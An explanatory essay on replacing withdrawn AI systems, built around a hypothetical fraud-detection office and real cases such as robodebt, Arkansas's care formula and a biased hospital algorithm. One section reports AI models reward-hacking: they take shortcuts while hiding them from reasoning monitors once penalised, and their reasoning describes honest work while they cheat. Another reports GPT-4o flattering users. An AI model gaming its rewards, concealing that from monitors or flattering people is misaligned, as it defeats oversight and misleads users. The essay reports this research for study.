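# Choosing a replacement for a withdrawn AI system without repeating its failure

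## What it means to withdraw and replace an AI system

Withdrawing an AI system means taking it out of use, for good or until further notice, after an organisation has begun to rely on it. Government agencies, hospitals, police forces and companies have all done so, sometimes under a court order and sometimes because hardly anyone used the tool. The task usually remains. A benefits office that switches off its fraud detector, for example, still has to decide who or what will check claims. The withdrawn system is the predecessor, and whatever takes over its task is the successor, which may be a repaired version, another vendor's product or a team of clerks. A successor can have the same fault that led to its predecessor's withdrawal, so choosing one takes more care than an ordinary purchase.

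### The model and the system around it

An AI system includes more than its model, although people often speak of "the AI" as if the model were all of it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that much of this literature blurs the boundary between the two. For present-day neural networks, it proposes defining a model as its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to one of its recitals, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, models are "essential components" of AI systems but need additions such as a user interface to become systems.

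Someone choosing a replacement has to define the system broadly, as the model together with its data, its settings, the staff procedure around it and the purpose it serves. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) similarly treats an algorithm as inseparable from the social relationships that keep it running. For example, Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, had to reboot its service desk chatbot. According to its chief information officer in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, the hospital "had not put the correct operational processes in place", and the part that let people opt out had failed. A better language model would probably have fixed neither problem.

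A hypothetical benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, and checks on a random sample suggest that about 2,000 involve fraud or a serious error. The office buys a model that scores every claim, and sends the 5,000 highest-scoring claims to investigators. They find something wrong in 1,000 of them. The other 4,000 claimants did nothing wrong, but each received a letter alleging fraud and lost their payments until they could clear their name. A newspaper publishes some of their stories, and the office switches the model off.

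The model is only the scoring formula, one of the system's five parts. The data include the old investigation files the vendor used to train the model and the office's income records, which show each claimant's yearly income divided by twelve. The main setting is the cut-off that produces 5,000 flags. Under the staff procedure, a clerk stops payment on the day of the flag, and the claimant must then prove that the claim is valid. The purpose is to recover overpayments. Suppose the office replaces only the model, buying a new one from a second vendor. The new model may be better, and some of the 4,000 may no longer be flagged. But a seasonal worker who earned a year's income in four months still appears in the records with a steady monthly wage, and a flag still stops the worker's rent money.

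The reversed burden of proof has real precedents. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) describes it in Australia's automated debt scheme, robodebt, and in the fraud detection system of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency. The closest parallel to the office as a whole is a Dutch case described in *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026). From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud, with dual nationality as one of the risk factors. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Switching off the algorithm did not settle the matter, as fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation by 2021.

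Frimpong calls what remains after a shutdown "AI debris": altered workflows, records that still contain the old system's labels, staff who have lost the habit of judging cases themselves, and responsibility that nobody has taken. The evidence is uneven. The Dutch record documents the harm to families and the slow redress very well. Frimpong has much less evidence that old routines survive, and concedes that any lasting influence of Amazon's discontinued hiring tool on its recruiters is inferred from plausible mechanisms. Still, no statistics are needed to see that the office's rule to stop payment on a flagged case stays in force until somebody rewrites it.

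### Neighbouring terms

Researchers mostly use the term "abandonment", but they define it differently. Johnson and colleagues define it as a decision by those with authority over an algorithm to stop developing, deploying or using it because of actual or potential harm, and they distinguish it from repair. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) drops the harm condition, so a project that ran out of money also counts, and uses "non-development" for systems that an organisation decided never to build. Unlike abandonment under either definition, withdrawal applies only to systems already in use and includes a temporary stop that ends in a relaunch.

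The European Commission's *Article 3*, the page of definitions for the EU AI Act, defines "withdrawal" as preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Taking a system out of service once deployers have it is a "recall". The benefits office's action is therefore closer to a recall under the Act, though people would ordinarily call it a withdrawal.

### Why organisations stop using systems

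The most detailed public count of withdrawn systems is still that of Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group. They found 61 automated decision systems, meaning technical systems designed to help or replace human decision-making, that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Agencies stopped 31 of these after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. Bans or moratoriums blocked the other 18 in advance. Of the 61 systems, 32 were for policing and law, and 12 were for welfare and detecting benefit fraud. For each system, the researchers recorded every factor that contributed to the decision to stop it.

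| Factor in the decision to pause or cancel | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
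| Other | 5 |
| Company stopped offering the system | 3 |

The categories overlap, with 147 entries in total, or about 2.4 factors per system, so the table does not show what share of cancellations protest or litigation caused alone. The most common factor was doubt about whether the system did its job, which appears more than twice as often as the agencies' own worries about fairness. Outside pressure was often a factor for systems already in use. Of those 31 cancellations, 17 involved critical media coverage and 18 followed a government review or a legal challenge.

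These numbers are old and incomplete. The team did its primary research between February and September 2020, before generative AI reached most offices, and does not claim to list every case. It found cases by asking experts and searching news reports, government documents and websites, so it would rarely have found an agency that quietly let a contract lapse. The share of cases with press coverage is therefore probably higher in the sample than among cancellations in general. Some of the bans counted as advance bans may also have come after local police had already tried facial recognition through outside suppliers.

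Johnson and colleagues built timelines of 40 well-documented campaigns against harmful algorithms, 24 of which ended with the algorithm being abandoned, and found six recurring phases. In discovery, outsiders learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. In diagnosis, they collect evidence, for instance by auditing its outputs or requesting public records. In dissemination, they take their criticism to the press, social media or the street. In dialogue, the critics and the algorithm's owner respond to each other. In the decision phase, the owner, a court or a legislature chooses to repair the algorithm, abandon it or leave it alone. In the last phase, death, the organisation moves away from the algorithm and the people it harmed seek redress. Cases can skip or repeat phases.

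Some AI systems are withdrawn much faster than others. When users reported that a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association was giving harmful advice, a vice-president first accused a critic of lying, but the chatbot was gone within a month of the first criticism, according to the *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*. Arkansas used an algorithm to allot hours of home care to disabled people until a state court invalidated it, after years of effort by beneficiaries and their lawyers. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to drop than algorithms embedded in official decisions, on which other procedures depend. The benefits office is in the harder position, and it also has 4,000 old accusations to deal with. Most owners in the study who abandoned a deployed algorithm never reviewed its past decisions.

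Most of the abandonments in that study were the owner's own choice. Relatively few owners explained their decision publicly, and those who did tended to mention harm. The study suggests that shareholders and financial projections may have played a part in some cases, and Chappidi and Singh give reasons to take that seriously. They drew up a list of possible factors in abandonment from academic, civil society and industry sources, then compared it with cases from an incident database and a survey of practitioners. Their six groups of factors are ethical concerns, feedback from those affected or involved, difficulties in development, organisational dynamics, scarce resources, and legal or regulatory concerns. Many of the factors that led organisations to abandon systems in practice had nothing to do with ethics. For example, the UK's science and technology department recently closed some internal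 AI pilots to speed up the replacement of outdated computer systems, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026).

There are newer counts, but none repeats the work of Redden and colleagues. The US government's inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses of AI outside defence and intelligence, and agencies had retired roughly 9% of them, or some 320, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Most entries were still in pilots or earlier stages, so the retired share of deployed systems must be well above 9%. The percentage doesn't show why agencies retired these systems, but it does suggest that retirement is routine and that the scandals researchers can study are a small and unrepresentative part of it. There are also trackers for single technologies. *New Database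 Tracking Cancelations of License Plate Reader Contracts* (beSpacific, 2026) describes the Institute for Justice's list of local governments that have dropped licence-plate readers since the start of 2025.

### Five ways to go on

After withdrawing an AI system, an organisation can repair and relaunch it, buy one from another vendor, build its own, hand the task to people or simple rules, or stop doing the task.

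Johnson and colleagues found that many owners tried to repair an algorithm before they abandoned it. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, objecting to how OpenAI had collected and processed personal data to train the underlying model. The service returned once OpenAI had added disclosure mechanisms, but Sun and colleagues point out that the disputed data may already have been embedded in the model, where the remedy could not remove it. A repair can therefore change what surrounds a model and leave the model as it was, which is the opposite of the benefits office's mistake. Other repairs change the model itself, as when outside investigators exposed flaws in a model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The medical records company Epic then rebuilt it with different inputs and a different target, and advised training it on each hospital's own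 data.

Changing vendor means a different company supplies the system, but the task stays automated. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that hospitals are dropping tools that Epic has made redundant. MUSC Health in South Carolina had planned to use a smaller vendor's tool for dealing with denials, which are insurers' refusals to pay, but switched to Epic's version at the last moment because it came out sooner. Neither example involves a harmful failure. For the benefits office, changing vendor would be the quickest way to get its flags back and would change the fewest parts of the old arrangement.

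City of Hope, a health system in California, stopped using a commercial AI tool for improving clinical documentation because of security and privacy concerns, then built its own in-house. Its technology chief calls the result successful, though Becker's Hospital Review gives no figures. An in-house team at the benefits office would control the cut-off and could see exactly what goes into a score. But it would still use the same investigation files and averaged incomes unless it chose to change them.

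An institution can return to human judgement quickly if people are still making those judgements. In 2020 British exam boards withdrew A-level grades that an algorithm had assigned, about a week after announcing them, and went back to teachers' assessments. When courts struck down eligibility algorithms, officials had a harder time because they had to devise a new process and train assessors. Simple rules are a cheaper option. The benefits office might check a random sample of claims, or every claim above a certain amount. But simple rules can still cause harm. The harmful algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied include hand-coded rules as well as machine learning.

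The last option is to stop doing the task altogether. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had used facial recognition in more than 200 shops to look for people it suspected of crime. It stopped after a Reuters investigation in 2020, and in 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred it from using the technology for five years. Rite Aid no longer matched faces but still had shoplifters, so whether it ended the task depends on how the task is described. The benefits office could likewise stop selecting claims for fraud investigation and continue correcting the errors its clerks find during ordinary work. This would end 4,000 false accusations a year, but the office would no longer find most of the 1,000 bad claims that the model had caught.

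## The cause of a failure and the reason for stopping

The factors that Redden and colleagues counted, such as press criticism and legal action, explain why public bodies stopped using their systems, but mostly don't explain what had gone wrong. Four things are easily confused: the harm, the event that revealed it, the reason for withdrawal and the failure cause. At the benefits office, the harm was that 4,000 claimants lost their payments and were falsely accused. The newspaper's stories revealed the harm, and the office withdrew the model because of the bad publicity. A failure cause is a condition without which the harm would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. The newspaper's stories weren't a failure cause, because claimants were already losing their rent money before journalists got involved.

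Suppose instead that the office had ignored the newspaper and a claimant had gone to court. The claimant's lawyer would challenge the letters rather than the data match, because defects in the letters are easier to prove. The judge finds that the office did not tell claimants what it suspected or how to answer, and orders it to stop until its letters include both. The ruling may be correct, but it doesn't cover the income records, because nobody asked the court about them. The office could comply fully by rewriting the letter, then switch the model back on. The seasonal worker with the averaged income would still be falsely accused, though the letter would now explain the accusation clearly.

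Somebody has to open the files to find the data fault. Suppose the office draws 200 of the 4,000 files at random and finds that in 120 of them the claim looked wrong only because of the averaged income. Averaging would then have caused roughly 2,400 of the false accusations. The rule that a clerk stops payment on the day of the flag caused all 4,000 losses of money. The averaging and the rule are both failure causes, and the court order doesn't remove either of them.

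### Where a cause can lie

A cause can lie in any part of the system, and a new vendor usually replaces only one or two parts.

| Place | Example at the benefits office | Would a new vendor remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal or target variable (what the model learns to predict) | The model predicts which claims past investigators marked as fraud | Only if the target changes too |
| Data | Income records show a yearly total divided by twelve | Not if the office supplies the records |
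| Model | The formula gives too much weight to a harmless detail | Usually |
| Threshold | The cut-off produces 5,000 flags a year | Not unless somebody resets it |
| Staff procedure | A clerk stops payment before hearing the claimant | No |
| Legal or policy purpose | The office recovers money on suspicion alone | No |

In *Outsourced & Automated*, a study of how US state governments buy AI, Fergusson (2023) attributes a system's accuracy to its data, its analytic technique and its programmed risk tolerance. The last two correspond to the model and the threshold. But an accurate system can still do harm if it predicts the wrong thing or if staff respond badly to a correct prediction.

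Michigan's unemployment fraud system, for example, failed partly because of its data. *Turning Lemons into Reflux* (2020), a catalogue of AI failures by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, reports that the system wrongly accused 40,000 residents and had an error rate as high as 93%. The system could not convert some data from older computer systems, and other records were missing, so it often made fraud findings without the information it needed. Because human supervision was weak, nobody dealt with the problem for over a year. MITRE points out that better supervision would still have left the state with data that may have been unusable for the purpose. A better model would also have left the state with that data.

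A fault in the model itself is the strongest reason to change vendor, although it can be hard to distinguish from a fault in the data. MITRE describes a model that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs but had learned to recognise rulers, which appeared only in the pictures of cancerous lesions. A new vendor would probably avoid this mistake if it trained on different photographs, but might repeat it if it trained on the same ones.

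The threshold can matter more than any of this. The benefits office investigates 5,000 claims a year, but only about 2,000 are bad. Even a perfect model that ranked every bad claim first would send investigators after 3,000 honest claimants, compared with 4,000 under the old model. It would prevent a quarter of the false accusations, and the rest would continue until the office investigated fewer claims. Correcting the income records would not remove them either, because other claims would move up the list to fill the 5,000 places. The averaging is still a cause of failure for an individual seasonal worker, but the quota limits how far better data or a better model can reduce the total number of false accusations.

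Staff procedures and purposes belong to the organisation, so no vendor can replace them. They can also spoil the data. MITRE explains that predictive policing software sends officers to an area, where they record more crime, and the new records lead the software to send still more officers. A second vendor's software would continue this loop if it used the same crime reports.

The problem with Australia's robodebt scheme was its purpose, which was to calculate welfare debts from averaged annual income. In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that this averaging was not enough to establish that a person owed the debt, so faster or tidier software would not have made the debts lawful.

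### The substitution test

One way to judge whether the model caused the failure is to ask whether a different, competent model would have done the same harm with the same target, data, threshold, staff procedure and purpose. If so, buying another model will not remove the cause. Accident investigators have long asked a similar question about people. The psychologist James Reason popularised a test, which he credited to Neil Johnston, of whether another qualified person in the same circumstances would have made the same error.

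The answer is often a matter of degree. At the benefits office, a competent substitute would still have done at least three quarters of the harm because of the quota alone. A buyer who imagines a substitute that detects every bad record will blame the old model for everything. A fairer comparison is an ordinary good product from another vendor. Where possible, the organisation should run one on the old cases, since different models can share errors for reasons that are hard to guess in advance.

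Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, came close to running this test on a real product. US hospitals and insurers used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Unusually, they could see the algorithm's inputs, scores and target. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

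Around the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, while white patients with the same score had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to qualify. The algorithm didn't use race as an input. It predicted patients' medical costs as a proxy for their need for care, and Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The study suggests that barriers linked to poverty, mistrust and the way doctors treat Black patients all contribute to this gap.

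The algorithm predicted costs well, and about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients. A salesperson could have presented those figures as proof that the algorithm was fair.

Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but the white patient's care will cost $10,000 and the Black patient's $8,199, a difference equal to the average gap. With a cut-off at $9,000, a model that predicts both costs perfectly will admit the white patient and turn away the Black patient, so better predictions can't fix the fault. Any vendor that trains a model to predict total cost in a population with this gap will build in the same fault, though the size of the fault will vary with the data.

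Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the target. Among the highest-risk 3% of patients, the share who were Black was 14.1% for the model that predicted total cost and 26.7% for the one that predicted active chronic conditions, compared with 17.7% for the commercial product on a slightly different sample. Training a new model on the old target therefore brought no improvement, but predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the share. It was still below the 46.5% reached in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the gap in health disappeared.

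The usual way of comparing algorithms would have missed all this. According to the study, the Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. The better replacement looks worse by that measure, because the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. The doctors who reviewed the scores did not correct much either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while random selection at each level of risk would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Enrolling the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have produced 29.2%. These numbers come from one hospital, but the argument depends only on the gap in spending, which other researchers had documented for decades.

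### When a repair hides the symptom

Some repairs remove the sign of a fault without fixing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working on a problem. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

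Terms related to openly discussed shortcuts became 61% less frequent, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who tracked only those terms would have thought the problem was nearly solved. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned.

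The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant. That is decent evidence that the penalty suppressed the mentions, but it doesn't show whether the penalty also led to more shortcuts.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar result in open models with a different penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original version. Models trained with this penalty still cheated, but their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem.

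The benefits office could easily do the same thing without any machine learning. If it judged its repair by the number of complaints, a gentler letter would look like progress, and a letter that didn't mention the right to appeal would look even better. It could also exempt the occupations the newspaper had written about. The office has to count false accusations and lost payments directly, including among claimants who never complain.

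### Root cause analysis and its critics

Many organisations use root cause analysis to find out why something failed. It is a family of methods that work backwards from a harmful event to the conditions that allowed it. Investigators assemble a timeline, interview the people involved and keep asking why each step happened. The method became common in industry and then in hospitals, where it was meant to shift attention from the nurse who gave the wrong drug to conditions such as two drugs having nearly identical packaging. This is an advantage, because without something like it the benefits office might simply blame the clerks.

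Asking why repeatedly can lead to different causes. One team might ask why the seasonal worker lost the rent money and learn that the model flagged the claim because the worker's income looked too high, and that it looked too high because the records divide yearly income by twelve. A second team might ask why the clerk stopped the payment and learn that a rule required it, and that managers wrote the rule because overpayments are hard to recover. The first team finds a cause in the data and the second finds one in policy, and both are right. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, a 2017 article about health care, Peerally and colleagues object to the name because it implies that investigators can find a single root or a very small number of them. A team that expects one root will tend to stop at the first plausible one.

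Stopping there would be risky for someone choosing a successor. If the office corrects its income records but keeps the rule on payments, the next false flag, whatever its cause, will still leave someone without rent money. It is safer to list every condition whose removal would have prevented much of the harm, then check which of them the successor would inherit. Each condition can later become a test.

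Critics also complain that the remedies are weak. Patient safety specialists call a remedy strong if it makes the error difficult or impossible, such as a connector that does not fit the wrong tube, and weak if it depends on people remembering to behave differently. In a 2018 study, *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, Hibbert and colleagues examined 227 root cause analyses from hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. They found no strong recommendation in 72% of the analyses.

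An American study, *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg and colleagues, 2017), found much the same in a review of 302 analyses from eight years at one academic medical institution. The most common of the 731 proposed solutions was training, at 20%, followed by process changes and reminders of existing policy. Several types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses.

Neither study proves that the method fails. The ratings reflect how well a type of remedy ought to work, and some events might have been more frequent without the analyses. But the preference for weak remedies is well documented, and it could easily arise at the benefits office. Training clerks to treat flags with caution is cheap and offends nobody. The stronger remedy is to change the software so that it cannot stop a payment until the claimant has had time to reply, and this would work with any vendor's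 model.

Experiments can also give better evidence of a cause than a chain of plausible answers. *Why do models task game*, a 2026 investigation, tries to distinguish between several explanations for why language models game their tasks. It found that gaming by one model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, depended on the model's apparent beliefs about oversight and about the grader's ability, and on whether partial success earned points. The benefits office could run a similar experiment by rescoring old claims with actual monthly incomes and changing nothing else.

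### Keeping the evidence

The office can only do that if the old model still runs and the old records still exist. Replacing a system tends to destroy both. The vendor closes the account, a hosted model goes offline, and clerks overwrite income records with newer ones. Before any of this happens, the office should save the following for every flagged claim and for a random sample of the others:

- the claimant's data as they stood on the day of the decision
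- the score, the cut-off and the exact version of the model
- what the clerk did, and when
- the letter, any reply from the claimant and the eventual outcome

The office needs the unflagged sample because flagged claims alone can't show what the model missed. It also needs a working copy of the model, or a contractual right to run it for a while longer. It should ask for this early, since a vendor that has already lost the customer has little reason to help. Fergusson reports that vendors routinely use trade secret law and contract terms to keep information about their systems private. The office should keep the saved accusations out of its working records, or a future model may learn from them that 4,000 honest people were suspects.

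*Article 73* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of high-risk AI systems, usually the companies that develop them, to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider must also investigate. It may repair the system, but to preserve evidence it must inform the authorities before making any change that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

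Article 73 formally applies from 2 August 2026, but it will probably have little practical effect on benefits systems before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed those rules and the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone Article 73, and A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions it did not postpone still apply from August 2026. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 into line with the Act.

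A buyer should not leave the evidence to the provider in the meantime. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, the provider's obligations pass to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, if the deployer cannot reach the provider. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, 24 hours without an answer is enough. An agency could therefore be responsible for an investigation while the logs are on someone else's servers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a different supervisor, the EU's AI Office, will oversee systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and under the amended Act the office can order operators to retain data and documents.

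The Act's postponed rules include a requirement to keep logs for at least six months. That would have been too short in Michigan, where the false accusations continued for more than a year before anyone dealt with the problem. The benefits office should keep its files until the last appeal has ended and the replacement has passed its tests.

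## The gap after withdrawal and the pressure to fill it

The benefits office can lock away its old files, but almost 2,000 new claims still arrive every week, and without the model nobody picks out the suspicious ones. The gap between a withdrawal and the successor's start always leaves somebody worse off, and managers who want to keep it short often have good reasons.

### The case for speed

The office's model found 1,000 bad claims a year, or about 19 a week. If each one costs the public $5,200, a week without checks costs about $100,000. In other services, the delay harms the people waiting. Someone who needs help with washing and eating needs it now, and a long evaluation could do more harm than the fault it is meant to find.

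Queues make a delay worse because the total waiting time grows faster than the delay. If 100 people join a queue at the start of each week and nobody leaves, they will have waited a combined 1,000 weeks by the end of the fourth week and 3,600 by the end of the eighth, so doubling the delay more than triples the total wait.

Going back to human work may not be easy either. The people who used to do it may have retired or changed jobs, and those who remain may be out of practice. The best evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where AI helps doctors spot growths in the bowel, and it is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors by Budzyń and colleagues, the share of unassisted procedures in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% once AI was in routine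 use. But *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI and found no significant loss. The experienced doctors among them found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it.

Neither study was randomised, and some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few procedures in the last phase. Both groups of doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, whereas clerks who have spent years following a model's flags have had no practice at choosing claims, so the clerks may have lost more skill than the doctors did.

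The law may also set a deadline. Medicaid is American public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes. Under *Timely determination of eligibility* in the Code of Federal Regulations, states have 90 days to decide whether someone applying because of a disability is eligible, and 45 days for other applicants. The rule makes an exception for emergencies beyond the agency's control, but an agency that has switched off its own faulty tool may struggle to claim this exception. The code's *State assurances* section covers Medicaid programmes that care for people at home who would otherwise need an institution. States must assure the federal government that they will re-evaluate everyone in these programmes at least once a year, and it can end a programme if a state doesn't give that assurance.

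### Arkansas without its formula

Arkansas came under most of these pressures in 2018, after a court stopped it from using its home-care algorithm. For about 17 years, nurses at the state's Department of Human Services had used their own judgement to set each disabled person's hours of care, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In January 2016 the department replaced their judgement with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). The formula used the answers to a 286-question assessment to put each person in one of 23 tiers, each with a set number of hours, from 6 to 81 a week. Nurses could not move anyone to a different tier.

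Legal Aid of Arkansas, which gives free legal help to people on low incomes, sued in January 2017 on behalf of seven recipients. By its count, the change had reduced hours for 47% of recipients and increased them for 43%. The seven had lost 43% of their hours on average. One woman, whose care fell from 40 hours a week to 19, testified that she had gone without food and had to stay in soiled clothes.

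On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the formula until it had properly adopted a rule authorising it. The department's public notice had not mentioned the new method, and a letter had told recipients that they would "continue to receive the same services". The formula was therefore withdrawn because of inadequate notice, and the department could comply with the order without changing any tier.

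Officials said the department could no longer enrol anyone in the programme or carry out regular reassessments of the 8,800 people already in it, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Within days, the department persuaded a council of state legislators to approve an emergency rule that brought the formula back. Judge Griffen suspended the rule, called it "a manufactured emergency" and found the department in contempt of court, Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding in 2019.

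Legal Aid argued that nurses could go back to setting the hours. The department raised this with the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that had approved the programme. An official replied in June that the agency "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, called the state's letter to the agency "slanted" and pointed out that nurses had used discretion alongside an electronic assessment before 2016. De Liban may have been right, but the federal government normally paid about 70% of the programme's costs and could withhold the money, so ignoring the reply would have been a serious risk for the state.

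Meanwhile, the backlog grew.

| Date in 2018 | Applications waiting for an award of hours | Enrollees overdue for reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June | 870 | 1,360 |
| End of August | 1,869 | 2,411 |
| Early October | almost 2,400 | more than 2,800 |

Between the first two dates the total rose by 2,050, or roughly 175 people a week. Mark White, a department official, told legislators in September that people waiting for care hours had ended up in institutions in "several instances", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. At the same hearing, De Liban said he knew of two people who had entered institutions because the formula had reduced their care. Both the formula and its absence could therefore lead to people entering institutions, and these counts are too vague to show which did so more often.

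White admitted that "there have been issues" with the formula but still asked the legislators to let the department use it again until a new system was ready, which the department hoped would be in January. Two committees recommended against this. One legislator, who was paralysed and enrolled in the programme, didn't want to delay other people's care but also didn't want the formula to assess them. The department nevertheless adopted a permanent rule after five public hearings, and on 8 October Griffen lifted the ban, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The formula had been out of use for 21 weeks. In December legislators approved a different method, which the department began using in January 2019.

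Nobody had shown over the summer that the formula was any better than in May, but the case for bringing it back grew stronger because more people were waiting. A fallback would have weakened that case, but the state gave up its fallback when it adopted the formula. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal approvals for its two earlier programmes expired once the new one took effect. The department had more than 15 months between the lawsuit and the ruling to find out what else the federal agency would accept. Griffen noted that officials had not testified to even asking whether the formula was compulsory. Asking earlier might have brought the same answer, but it would have given the department more time to design a method that the agency could approve.

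### Interim arrangements

An interim arrangement is how an organisation does the task between withdrawing a system and starting its successor. The organisation can have people make the decisions, return to an earlier version, limit the system to fewer cases or suspend only the function that causes the harm.

Only 2% of all claims are bad, so if clerks at the benefits office chose 5,000 at random, they would find about 100 bad ones, compared with the model's 1,000. Experienced clerks would probably do better than chance, but they would still see the averaged incomes and, unless somebody warned them, might well suspect the same seasonal workers.

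The office could also keep using the model for fewer claims. If it investigated only the 1,000 highest-scoring claims each year, it could falsely accuse at most 1,000 people a year. Excluding seasonal workers would be more precise but harder, because the averaged records don't show who is seasonal.

The office could also keep all 5,000 flags but continue paying each claimant until an investigator has finished. The 4,000 honest claimants would still receive an alarming letter, but they would keep their rent money, and the office would still find the 1,000 bad claims. It would lose some money by paying those claims for longer. Managers could change the rule in a day, though they would have to explain to the newspaper why the model was still running.

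Returning to an earlier version can be quick, as OpenAI showed in April 2025. It had updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

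The rollback removed the update and the training changes that came with it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together made the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The rollback didn't fix the testing that had let the update through. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked the new version, so the company launched it even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

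The restored version was also sycophantic, though apparently less so. OpenAI had released it in late March and didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In August the company acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

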